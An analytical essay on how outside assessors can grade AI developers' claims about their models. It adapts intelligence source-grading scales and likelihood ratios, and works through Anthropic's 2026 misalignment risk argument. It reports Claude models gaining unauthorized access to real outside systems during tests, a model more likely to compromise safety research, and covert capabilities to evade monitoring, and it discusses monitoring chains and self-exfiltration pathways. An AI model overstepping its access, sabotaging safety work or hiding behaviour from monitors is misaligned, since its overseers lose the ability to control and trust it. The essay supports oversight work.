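# How to Grade AI Developers' Claims About Their Own Models

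## What developers publish and how intelligence analysts grade a source

A small number of companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, build the most capable AI models. They also write most of what outsiders know about what those models can do, how dangerous they might be, and how staff tested and protected them. A developer claim is a statement by one of these companies on any of those subjects. An assessor is anyone who has to decide how far to rely on such claims, usually without the means to repeat the work behind them. Assessors include scientists who write international assessments of AI risk and analysts in government institutes.

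Intelligence services have faced a similar problem for decades. An officer receives a report from someone who knows things the officer does not, and whose reasons for talking may be good or bad. Before passing the report on, the officer has to record how much trust it deserves. The scales officers use for this are short and fairly crude. They apply to AI companies better than one might expect, though an AI company is an unusual informant.

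### The documents

Developers make most of their detailed claims in system cards, which they publish with new models to report tests of capability and safety. Google and some others call them model cards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, lists their usual contents as results of tests before release, basic details of training, and likely limitations. The developer's own research and safety staff write the card for a wide audience, from customers choosing a coding assistant to officials worried about pathogens.

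A risk report is narrower and more argumentative. The developer makes its case for how much catastrophic risk its models pose as of a stated date. Safety staff write the report mainly for expert reviewers and policymakers, who can accept every test result in it and still reject the conclusion.

Safety frameworks come earlier, at least in principle. In a framework, a developer sets out what it will do if a future model has a dangerous ability. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. Meta's, for example, has a risk level at which the company will not release a model and a higher one at which it will stop development. Policy and safety staff draft frameworks for governments and the public. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) explains that California's transparency law, SB 53, now requires developers to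 post their frameworks on their websites.

The other channels are looser. Researchers and communications staff write blog posts for customers and the general public, and sometimes a finding appears only in a post. Executives giving interviews often speak from memory, to a journalist's audience that includes investors and possible recruits. In closed briefings, company staff speak to officials or a chosen group of experts, who may learn more than the public does but usually cannot repeat it, so nobody else can challenge it. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require a similar kind of disclosure, in which developers report confidentially each quarter on catastrophic risk from their internal use of AI. Lawyers and finance staff write securities filings for investors and the market regulator. These filings tend to contain little about safety testing, but a false sentence in one can bring heavier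 legal penalties than the same sentence in an interview.

### Why assessors depend on company evidence

Bengio and colleagues treat this dependence as one of the basic difficulties of AI policy. Developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems they found and how the model did on internal tests, but they keep much of this private. Some of their reasons are legitimate, such as security and intellectual property, but silence about training data can also hide bad practice, such as using unlicensed material.

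Outsiders also cannot easily redo the work. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the largest training runs will pass $1 billion by 2027 if costs keep growing about 3.5-fold a year, as they have since 2020. Leading companies also have internal models more capable than anything they offer to the public, so even a well-funded outside laboratory may be studying the wrong model.

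The *International AI Safety Report* puts an asterisk in its reference list beside any work that a for-profit AI company published, or that has authors mostly from such companies. In the Report's table of general-purpose AI systems, eleven of the twelve language models have an asterisked reference, since hardly anyone else is in a position to describe them. The chapter on cyberattacks cites five references, all with asterisks, for its statement that developers increasingly report attackers using their models, some of them with links to states. One of the five is a company's account, from November 2025, of an attacker who used its models to automate 80–90% of the effort of a break-in. In the body of the chapter, Bengio and colleagues properly attribute this account to an AI developer. The summary at the head of the chapter presents what looks like the same incident as fact, without mentioning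 a developer. Nothing suggests that the account is false, but someone who reads only the summary can't take its source into account when deciding how much to trust it.

The same experts found few outside assessments of whether companies comply with their own safety frameworks, little public information on which to base such assessments, and no standard external audit. They also found no established mechanism for checking a developer's decision, before release, that a risk is acceptable.

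An asterisk helps, but it shows only who wrote a claim. It doesn't distinguish a boast from an embarrassing admission, or show whether anybody could check the claim. Intelligence analysts make more distinctions when they grade a source.

### Two grading scales

The best-known scale is the Admiralty Code. Defence and security organisations have used it widely since the 1940s, according to Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025). In NATO's version, set out in *Allied Joint Doctrine for Intelligence, Counter-Intelligence and Security* (2016), an analyst gives each report a letter for the reliability of the source and a number for the credibility of the information. The last column of the table paraphrases the US Army's explanations of the numbers, as given in the encyclopedia article *Intelligence source and information reliability*.

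| Letter | Reliability of the source | Number | Credibility of the information | Grounds for the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources | Logical, fits other information, and independent sources confirm it |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true | Logical and fits other information, but without confirmation |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true | Reasonably logical and agrees with some other information |
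| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful | Possible but not logical, with no other information on the subject |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable | Not logical, and other information contradicts it |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged | No basis for deciding either way |

The letter rests mainly on past performance. Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, explained it as an estimate of how often a source's reports turn out to be true. A 2003 NATO standard, discussed in the essay *From Unreliable Sources*, reserved A for a "tried and trusted" source and E for one that had proved unworthy of any confidence, with B, C and D in between. F is for a source with no history, and 6 is for a statement that the analyst has nothing to compare with. It is easy to confuse this lack of information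 with a low grade, which matters for AI because a claim about a new ability often has no precedent.

NATO tells analysts to grade the source's reliability and the information's credibility independently. Even a very reliable source is sometimes wrong, and a true report does not make its source reliable. Information that seems probably true gets a B2 if it comes from a usually reliable source. Information that other sources have confirmed gets a D1 if it comes from a usually unreliable one.

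People find it hard to keep the two marks separate. Samet tested 37 US Army captains who were close to finishing an intelligence course, and about three-quarters of them treated the marks as highly correlated. In an earlier field exercise, 74% of all the ratings officers gave were B2. (Critics have other complaints about letter grades, chiefly that their definitions are vague.) An assessor could make the same mistake with an AI company. If a developer known for being careful publishes a surprising result, an assessor who would have given the company a B might give the result a 2 without looking much further.

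NATO's scheme has no separate mark for whether the source was in a position to know. Under the doctrine, analysts should still consider this, because it affects both marks. Details of a weapon carry more weight from a technician than from a casual observer outside the factory.

British police forces and other law-enforcement agencies have used a scale that builds this in. In HMRC's *The National Intelligence Model (5x5x5)*, guidance from the UK tax authority, the letters run from A, always reliable, to D, unreliable, with E for an untested source. The numbers work quite differently from NATO's:

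1. The information is true without reservation.
2. The source knows it personally, but the officer does not.
3. The source does not know it personally, but something corroborates it.
4. The officer cannot judge it.
5. The officer suspects that it is false or malicious.

A second number, also from 1 to 5, controls who may see the report. HMRC gives the example of material from NCIS, a national criminal intelligence body, which usually arrived graded B35. Most of the sources were in the financial sector and reported on the customers of banks, accountants and solicitors. The B meant that the source was mostly reliable, the 3 that the source lacked first-hand knowledge but other evidence supported the information, and the 5 that the material needed special handling.

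Grade 2 describes the ordinary developer claim almost exactly, because the people who ran the test know the result and the assessor does not. On NATO's scale, the same claim might get a 2, a 3 or a 6, depending on how plausible it seemed, and the grade would not show that the claim depends entirely on one source with direct knowledge. When an executive repeats the finding in an interview, the claim no longer comes from someone with that knowledge. *From Unreliable Sources* multiplies the share of information preserved at each link in such a chain. If the first link preserves half of the information and the second preserves nine-tenths of what reaches it, the listener receives 0.5 × 0.9, or 45%.

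### From the witness to four questions

First-hand witnesses are often wrong, and for different reasons. David Schum, a scholar of evidence, and his collaborator Gheorghe Tecuci analyzed witnesses in finer detail than either scale does. *From Unreliable Sources* gives a version of their analysis in which a source needs both competence and credibility. Competence consists of access to the matter and enough understanding to interpret it. Credibility has three components. Veracity means that the source believes its own statement. Objectivity means that the belief came from evidence rather than hope or expectation. Observational sensitivity means that the source's eyes or instruments were good enough to notice what was there.

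Suppose a developer reports that its model cannot help a novice build a weapon. Staff might know otherwise, which would be a failure of veracity. They might have tested honestly but stopped looking once the results were good, with a launch date close, which would be a failure of objectivity. Or they might have looked hard but used a weak test that never brought out the model's best performance. The system card would contain the same sentence in all three cases. Only the first is a lie, so an assessor who asks only whether the company is lying checks for just one of several ways the claim could be wrong.

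Schum uses "credibility" to describe the witness, while NATO uses it to describe the statement. The simplest fix is to keep NATO's meaning and call each of Schum's attributes by its own name.

*From Unreliable Sources* includes the objection that one item on his list, understanding, is unnecessary because people can pass on information they do not grasp. For example, a mole might get an unwitting colleague to give the enemy secrets that the colleague thinks are false. The objection is sound for raw material, such as full transcripts of a test, because readers may find something in them that the company's own staff missed. It is weaker for conclusions, which make up most of a system card, because the quality of a conclusion depends on the understanding of whoever drew it.

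Four questions cover nearly all of this. First, what does the company gain if people believe the claim (motive)? A reward for one particular answer can distort both veracity and objectivity, and an assessor outside the company can rarely tell which. Second, how have the company's earlier claims turned out (track record)? This is mainly what NATO's letter grade measures. Third, was the company, or the particular person speaking for it, in a position to know (access)? That depends on the quality of the test as well as on whether the person was present. Fourth, could someone outside the company check the claim, and with what (verifiability)?

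Verifiability differs slightly from the intelligence scales. NATO gives a report a 1 only if it has been confirmed. With a new model, confirmation may take months or never come, so it helps to know whether a claim can be checked even before anyone checks it. Some claims can be checked with just a subscription to the product, but others require much more. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside assessment of leading developers, defines an audit partly as verification of their safety and security claims by a third party with "deep, secure access to non-public information". An assessor with only the published document cannot verify claims that require such access.

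### An unusual informant

In most intelligence work, sources who saw little, such as a bystander across the street, also tend to have little stake in being believed. A developer knows more about its models than anyone else, and it also gains the most from being believed, because customers, investors and regulators all act on what it publishes. Competition strengthens this incentive because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious rival.

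*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* argues, however, that developers have only weak incentives to mislead in their reports, because the frameworks that SB 53 makes them publish leave a written record, and regulators can confront them with it if a claim turns out to be incomplete or false. This record does restrain developers, but only if someone eventually finds out that a claim is wrong, and outsiders need access to check claims about a company's internal models. Encouragingly, the paper reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to their most capable internal models for the first assessment of internal risk across several companies, although this access depended on the companies' consent.

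The developer is also very often the only source, which may be the most awkward of the three features. According to *From Unreliable Sources*, information from a single uncorroborated source can never be more reliable than the source and the channel it came through. A second, independent source can make the information much more reliable. Suppose an analyst needs a seven-digit code and asks someone who cannot remember it. The person guesses, and the guess alone is worthless. Then a second person, who has never spoken to the first, guesses the same seven digits. The chance of a random match is one in ten million, so unless both were repeating some familiar number, such as a local taxi firm's, the analyst now very probably has the code, even though neither person trusted their own memory. A company's system card, blog post and interview about the same test are all one source, so their agreement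 does not make the claim more reliable.

### What a claim is worth as evidence

Behind all these scales there is a short piece of arithmetic. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. To update a belief, multiply:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 80% is odds of 4 to 1. "Prior" means before considering the evidence, and "posterior" means after.

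Suppose that four in five used cars of a certain type and age have never crashed, so the prior odds that one of them has a clean history are 4 to 1. The seller of one such car says it has never crashed. If sellers of clean cars say this 98% of the time and sellers of crashed cars say it 70% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 0.98 / 0.70 = 1.4, and the posterior odds are 4 × 1.4 = 5.6 to 1. The seller's claim raises the probability of a clean history only slightly, from 80% to about 85%.

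Suppose the seller admits to a crash. On the same figures, 30% of sellers with crashed cars would admit it, and 2% of sellers with clean cars would report a crash by mistake. The likelihood ratio in favour of a crash is 0.30 / 0.02 = 15. The prior odds of a crash were 1 to 4, so the posterior odds are 15 to 4, and the probability of a crash rises from 20% to about 79%. The admission is much stronger evidence than a denial from the same seller about the same car because it is a statement against interest, which is a statement that harms the speaker if people believe it. Sellers seldom make such statements unless they are true.

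*From Unreliable Sources* relates this to the Admiralty Code, where NATO's number corresponds roughly to the prior and its letter to the likelihood of getting such a report. For a developer's claim, the hard figure to estimate is the denominator of the likelihood ratio, the probability that the company would have published the same sentence if it were false. Dishonesty raises that probability, and so does a weak test. If staff would have seen a reassuring result whether or not the model was dangerous, the ratio is 1 and the assessor learns nothing from the claim, even if everyone who worked on the system card was sincere.

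## Splitting a document into claims and asking what could check each one

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August is 186 pages long and contains measurements, guesses about hidden behaviour and plans for later models. No single likelihood ratio could fit all of these, so an assessor starts by splitting the document into separate claims.

Even a short passage can contain several. In an April 2026 risk update on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". It added that it would need to speed up its safety work to keep risks low. It also saw "an achievable path to significant improvement" on the alignment failures it had found, meaning the ways in which the model did not behave as its developers intended. Written out separately, the claims are:

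- The overall risk is very low.
- The risk is higher than it was for earlier models.
- Safety work at its present pace will not keep risks low.
- Staff found alignment failures in the model.
- Staff can reduce these failures significantly.

These claims deserve different grades. Anthropic's staff saw the alignment failures themselves, and admitting to them doesn't help the company. The claim that staff can reduce them is a prediction. The comparison with earlier models is easier to support than the words "very low", because staff can run the same tests on old and new models without deciding how much risk a given score represents.

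### Version, date and scope

Each claim needs a model version, because models are easy to confuse. Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 are two configurations of one underlying model, so a result for one may not hold for the other. Companies mix up their own models too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview originally attributed a quotation to that model that came from an older one, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic removed the quotation the next day.

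The assessor should also record the date of the claim and the edition of the document it came from. In the system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the executive summary at first gave the alignment risk as "low", while a later section gave it as "very low". Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary to "very low" on June 25. In August, the company raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Anyone who compared the August rating with the summary in an early copy of the card would have seen no change.

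Scope means what the company looked at. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. Staff found the three incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this scan missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, from January.

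The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the company found nothing else as severe. In July, an assessor could accurately write "three incidents in a search of about 141,000 transcripts", but writing only "three incidents" was risky. The later result needs the same care because it depends on what the initial scan flagged and how well Claude reviewed those transcripts.

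### Observation, inference and conclusion

The assessor also marks each claim as an observation, an inference or a conclusion. An observation is something staff saw or measured. An inference is what the observation seems to show about the model. A conclusion is a judgement about risk or about what the company should do.

OpenAI's April 2025 report on its model o3 shows why it helps to check an observation separately from the inference drawn from it. On a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, o3 scored 59%, the same as the older o1, which suggests that o3 was no better at this kind of work. But OpenAI had used a version of the test in which the model picks a single correct answer. SecureBio, which developed the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model has to find every correct answer. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) point out in *What do model reports say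 about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that SecureBio measured 44% for o3 and 35% for o1 on this harder version. OpenAI's observation was correct, but the inference that o3 was no better was wrong, possibly because both models had reached the ceiling of the easier version.

### Eight types of claim

How a claim could be checked depends mostly on its type. Nearly every claim in a system card or risk report belongs to one of eight types.

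| Type | Example | What could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Test score | o3 scored 59% on a virology test | The same test on the same model |
| Capability present | Claude models got into real outside systems | One well-documented success |
| Capability absent | Gemini 2.5 Pro could not consistently get someone past the main obstacles to making a weapon | A determined effort to make the model do it |
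| Safeguard works | Filters stop a model from helping with biological weapons | Attempts to get past the filters, and records of where they were running |
| Procedure followed | Staff searched 481 million transcripts | Logs, or someone who was there |
| Model's dispositions | Mythos 5 very probably has no severe, widespread misalignment that staff missed | Tests of behaviour and study of the model's internals, neither of them conclusive |
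| Effect on the company's own research | Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily replace entry-level researchers | Records of work done with and without the model |
| Forecast | Staff can significantly reduce the alignment failures they found | Time, if the forecast has a date and a definite outcome |

Showing that a model lacks a capability takes very different evidence from showing that it has one. One success proves that a model can do something, but even a hundred failures don't prove that it can't, because a better prompt, better tools or more attempts might have worked. For example, Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research ability that allowed the model one attempt. The score rose to about 0.72 when it was recalculated to allow several attempts. A claim that a capability is absent is therefore partly a claim about elicitation, the effort that staff made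 to bring out the model's best performance.

Claims about safeguards also contain two claims, that the safeguard stops what it should and that it was switched on. Outsiders who attack a filter test only the first. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's filters were off for one group of users for eleven months. Attacks on the public product would not have revealed this.

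Claims about procedure can be wrong, even though they seem the safest type because a company should know what it did. On June 25, Anthropic also had to correct its account of how it ran a test called BenchCAD. The system card had described a grading change that staff had not yet made when they produced the published scores.

Evidence about a company's own research is often weaker than the wording suggests. In early 2026 Anthropic claimed that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the jobs of its entry-level researchers. Most of its tests of autonomous work had become saturated, meaning that models scored too high for the tests to distinguish levels of ability. So the company relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff members, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. The survey recorded how 16 people answered questions, and any conclusion about the model's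 abilities is an inference from those answers.

### The misalignment argument in Anthropic's August 2026 report

Anthropic's August report covers three threats: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. The part on misalignment is good to practise on because the company numbered its claims. Anthropic published the report on August 14, but its coverage date is July 15, before Claude Opus 5 came out. The misalignment argument is mainly about Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2. Anthropic does not plan to release Model 2, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

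An assessor needs the company's definitions before grading its claims. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long commentary by Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), sets out Anthropic's. A computation inside a model is misaligned if a reasonable person who fully understood the situation would consider it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution (Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave), and if it influences the output or plausibly could. The computation does not have to be observable. Misalignment is known if staff have reason to think it exists. It is pervasive if it occurs across a broad range of inputs, so that one would expect it to show up in training or testing, and context-dependent if it occurs so narrowly that staff could plausibly miss it.

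Anthropic then divides the risk among three kinds of misalignment: known, unknown but severe and pervasive, and unknown but severe and context-dependent. For each kind:

risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of that harm that nothing prevents

Mowshowitz calls these steps accounting identities. They are true by definition, so an assessor can skip them and grade the eight claims that supply the values.

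| Claim | What Anthropic asserts | What an outsider could do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Test Mythos 5, but not Model 2 |
| 2 | Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Study the incidents that Anthropic has published |
| 3 | Unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Test how Mythos 5 behaves, but not how Anthropic trained it |
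| 4 | Expected harm from unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment is low | Very little, since nobody knows which contexts to try |
| 5 | Something would probably prevent catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment | Very little without internal logs |
| 6 | It is somewhat likely that something would prevent catastrophe from unknown pervasive misalignment | Question the reasoning |
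| 7 | The company's list of threats is sufficient | Look for a threat that is missing |
| 8 | Risk from misalignment that someone engineered on purpose is low | Study known methods of tampering, but not the company's internal defences |

Most of the eight claims depend on Claim 1, which concerns covert capabilities. Anthropic uses this term for a model's ability to deliberately undermine the methods that staff use to watch and test it. The evidence is that its models perform poorly at reasoning without writing their thoughts down, leaving things out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions and misbehaving only at chosen moments.

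Much of the remaining argument is that staff looked for serious misalignment and saw none. If a misaligned model could hide its misalignment, staff would see none whether or not the model was misaligned, and the likelihood ratio would be 1. Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false, and it lists as a limitation of its analysis that the model's covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes. An assessor should record this dependence, because a low grade for Claim 1 has to lower the grades of the claims that depend on it.

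Claim 3 also gets some of its strength from how pervasive misalignment is defined. If it is the kind one would expect to show up in training or testing, it is unlikely to exist and remain unknown. That moves much of the difficulty to Claim 4, where Mowshowitz finds the arguments weak and based mostly on the company's experience suggesting that harm is unlikely.

Anthropic supports Claim 3 with four sub-claims, some of which are easier for outsiders to check than others. The first is that earlier, less capable models showed no such misalignment, which outsiders can partly examine because many of those models are public. The second draws on experiments in which staff deliberately trained models to misbehave and found the results easy to spot. Other researchers could run similar experiments on their own models, though they could not reproduce Anthropic's training. The third is that the training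 of Mythos 5 and Model 2 was somewhat unlikely to produce hidden misalignment, which outsiders can't judge without knowing what the training was. The fourth relies on the company's alignment assessment, and its value depends on how far evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested) distorts the results. Mowshowitz singles out the second and third as hard for an outsider to evaluate.

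Part of Claim 5, on a misaligned model misusing the company's own systems, depends on a chain of four steps. The model would need many attempts to do reversible harm, many of those attempts would happen where Anthropic monitors its models, the monitors would catch at least one, and staff would then stop the harm. Each step sounds likely. But if each had a 90% chance of holding, given the ones before it, the whole chain would have only about a 66% chance (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). The 90% is only for illustration, since Anthropic's wording is "likely", and an outsider has almost no way to estimate the real figures.

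Claim 7 is the easiest to challenge without any access. Anthropic lists eight pathways to catastrophe, such as a model copying itself out of the company's control or poisoning the training data of later models. One serious pathway missing from the list would count against the claim. Mowshowitz argues that the list concentrates on intentional harm. In the events at OpenAI that led up to a hack of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, he thinks much of the damage was incidental, including damage to a training process.

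The overall rating for misalignment risk is a conclusion. Anthropic raised it from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, but the change did not follow from the eight claims. Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but chose "low" because it had become less certain of them. Mowshowitz objects that Claim 8 already puts one part of the risk at "low", so the total could hardly be lower. No strict definition separates "very low" from "low" or "medium". Outsiders can check that the rating went up and what reasons Anthropic gave, but they cannot check whether "low" is correct until somebody attaches a number or an observable outcome to it.

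The change is also hard to trace to particular claims, because the claim numbers in the two reports do not correspond. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February, the matching part was about sabotage, and Claim 1 was about prior expectations.

### An order of verifiability

The claims in a report like this can be ranked by how much an outsider has to take on trust. From least to most, the order is:

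1. **Machine-checked proof.** A computer program verifies every step, and anyone can run the program.
2. **Public test on a released model.** Anyone with an account and enough money can repeat it.
3. **Internal test with full method.** Outsiders cannot run the same test, but they can judge its design and build something similar.
4. **Summary of an internal test.** The company gives a result and a few details.
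5. **Bare conclusion.** The company states a judgement without the evidence for it.
6. **Redacted evidence.** The company says that it has evidence, but has removed it from the public document.

This order ranks claims by how easily someone could catch a mistake, not by how likely a mistake is, so a bare conclusion can still be true and a public test can be a poor measure of anything that matters.

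Formal proof, at the top of the order, can check almost no safety claims. A proof checker can confirm that a mathematical argument is valid, but nobody can yet write "this model will not help a terrorist" as a theorem. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a system that uses cryptography to prove a narrower claim, that a particular model produced an output. The provider first commits to a model, in effect by publishing a fingerprint that it cannot change later. With each answer, it can then supply a short proof, of a type called a zkSNARK, that the committed model produced the answer. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the model.

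Users today cannot confirm that the model answering them is the one the developer names. Anthropic gives the example of a routing service that secretly swaps in another model to save money. An outsider who fails to reproduce a published score may therefore have tested a different model. With FlashProve, a developer could show that its published test answers came from the same model that customers use.

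The proof would not show that the questions were good, that staff graded the answers correctly or that the model was trying. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that FlashProve is still a prototype, with an overhead of 70 to 95 times. A test that normally needs an hour of computing would therefore need three or four days.

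A claim can seem to rest on a public test when it actually rests on the developer's own version. Anthropic used its own version of ECI, an index of AI capability that also has a public leaderboard, and renamed it in the Mythos Preview card so readers could tell the two apart. A claim can also become harder to check after publication. In June 2026, a US export-control order barred foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic temporarily shut both models down for everyone. During the shutdown, nobody outside the company could repeat any test on them.

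The lower categories are common. In 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 generally did better than an earlier model on three simulated computer networks but gave no score, so this claim is a summary. Meta said it had tested its Llama 4 models for dangerous biological and cyber abilities but did not share the results, which leaves a bare conclusion.

Redacted evidence comes last because graders may be tempted to give credit for evidence they haven't seen. The missing text might support the conclusion strongly or barely at all. Companies can have good reasons for removing it. In its April update on Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it had removed text that might help people misuse the model, as well as commercially sensitive text with too little public benefit to justify publishing it. It showed the removed text to an internal review team.

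A reader should trust a redacted claim more if someone outside the company has read the missing part. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked from Anthropic's internal version of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) states whether its findings depended on redacted information.

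### How well companies document their claims

*From Claims to Compliance*, a study by Mahule presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, graded 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment from 68 model cards on Hugging Face and 24 reports from HELM, a university project that tests many models in a standard way. It found that 38.1% of the claims were well supported, 20.1% had no support, and about 42% fell in between. Safety claims did worst, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsupported.

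The interval around the 38.1% runs from 33.5% to 42.8%, so chance in the choice of claims is unlikely to explain the low figure. These percentages don't apply directly to the leading companies, though, because anyone can post a model on Hugging Face, often with a card of a page or two, and the HELM reports are not company documents. The percentages also measure only whether claims were supported, and many of the unsupported ones may have been true.

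Reed and colleagues examined the 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They checked each test of chemical or biological knowledge against STREAM, a checklist of what a reader needs to know about such a test. For most tests, two analysts scored every item separately. All three authors then settled disagreements and sent the results to the companies for comment.

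At least one report met 16 of 23 items at least partly, and eight of them fully. Individual tests did worse. Two of the OpenAI tests met 11 of 20 and 8 of 22 items that applied. The best-documented test in the Claude report met 11 of 23, and the best-documented test in the Gemini report met 5 of 19.

None of the three companies met the remaining seven items. They gave no sample questions, no full account of elicitation and no concrete statement of what result would have proved their conclusions wrong. By STREAM's standard, none of these tests came with a full method, so they count as summaries in the order of verifiability. The authors had also chosen companies already among the most open, and others published too little to compare.

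Developers also often left out the reasoning that should connect scores to conclusions. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats, but it did not explain how it had decided that they were not yet past that point. On one of its four tests, o3 did so well that OpenAI said the test was approaching saturation, and on the other three the model matched or beat human experts. Anthropic placed Claude Sonnet 4 below its threshold for stronger biological safeguards, but mostly did not explain what the thresholds on individual tests meant.

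A few months later, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were all saying that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological abilities, and that filters and security kept the risk down. These claims about safeguards had replaced claims that models lacked the abilities. Anthropic and OpenAI published decent evidence that their filters were hard to get past. Google DeepMind published very little, and xAI said it had filters without explaining what they were. The companies had stopped making some of their least convincing claims, but assessors now needed to know about filters and security, which are harder to examine from outside than a test score.

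A more recent analysis suggests that better documentation has not solved the problem. Researchers at the Norwegian institute Simula compared the Mythos 5 and Fable 5 card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. They report in *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest scores. Some scores depend on internal software or private evaluation methods, and others on very large amounts of computing power or settings that customers cannot use. Anthropic had also added a safeguard that lowers the model's performance on some advanced tasks without explicitly telling the user. An outsider who repeated a test could therefore get a lower score than the company did and not know why.

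Simula's sharpest criticism is that the card disclosed unfavorable results under a reassuring headline. The UK's AI safety institute had found that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. The model had also become worse at resisting malicious instructions hidden in its input and at handling conversations about self-harm. Simula found a similar pattern in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5, and judged that Anthropic disclosed more than its competitors about some subjects.

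An assessor can avoid this by listing claims from the body of the document before reading the summary. The assessor also needs the rates behind the "seven times" figure, because a rise from 1% to 7% and a rise from 0.01% to 0.07% are both sevenfold.

### Reading an omission

The list of claims should note any claim that a reader would expect but the document doesn't make. A claim may be missing because staff didn't run the test, disliked the result, thought it too dull or too dangerous to publish, or ran out of time.

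A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a missing result counts as evidence. Suppose a company compares its model with human experts on a test of dangerous knowledge. It publishes the comparison 90% of the time when the model does worse than the experts, which is the reassuring result, and 50% of the time when the model does better. A missing comparison is then five times as likely if the model did better (0.50 / 0.10 = 5). Starting from even odds, the probability that the model beat the experts rises to about 83%. If the company never publishes such comparisons, the ratio is 1 and a missing comparison isn't evidence either way.

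So the assessor needs some idea of what the company would normally have published, and competitors' reports are one guide. The Gemini 2.5 Pro report gave no scores for human experts, while the o3 and Claude reports gave them for the virology test. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores to the six Gemini results, the model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The omission may have had an innocent reason, since the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test than the model, but the missing scores would have changed how most readers understood the results.

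The company's own earlier documents are usually a better guide, because they show what it was able and willing to publish. Simula noticed that Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about contamination, where a model's training data includes the answers to its tests. Caveats can also disappear. In the card for Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic wrote that one set of biology tests was saturated and could no longer rule out dangerous ability. In the card for the next generation, it reported that its models were below the threshold on those tests but did not repeat the warning.

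A report's scope sometimes fully explains an omission. The August risk report has no rating for Claude Opus 5 because the model came out after the coverage date. Mowshowitz finds it odd that the report does not treat cyberattacks as one of its main threats. Anthropic's stated reason is that they are not catastrophic enough on their own, which readers can at least dispute.

### Claims too vague to check

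All of this assumes that companies make claims definite enough to check. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works on outside investigations at METR, argues that they mostly do not on the most serious question, whether humans might lose control of AI. Cotra finds their claims about this risk "far too high-level and imprecise" to verify or disprove. No company has published a set of claims that covers all the important questions, and no settled method exists for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. A good score on an alignment test may only mean that training taught the model to do well on such tests.

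Cotra concludes that the field needs new evidence more than verification. Cotra wants investigators to behave like scientists, forming their own hypotheses about risk, looking for ways to test them and publishing as much of the evidence as they can. Rival companies, which find it hard to share details privately, could then copy what works. Scientists who do not profit from faster progress could join the debate, and the public could tell a tough investigator from a friendly one, which is difficult when investigators publish only a verdict. Cotra admits that this has limits, as METR's own report on the Hugging Face incident described its methods but did not include the prompts or the code.

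The August risk report supports much of this objection. It is one of the most carefully structured documents any company has published on the subject, yet its central rating has no strict definition. But the objection is strongest for conclusions and claims about a model's dispositions. Test scores, procedures and accounts of incidents are usually specific enough to check, given access. Grading is still necessary when there is new evidence, because somebody has to decide how far to trust the investigators who produce it.

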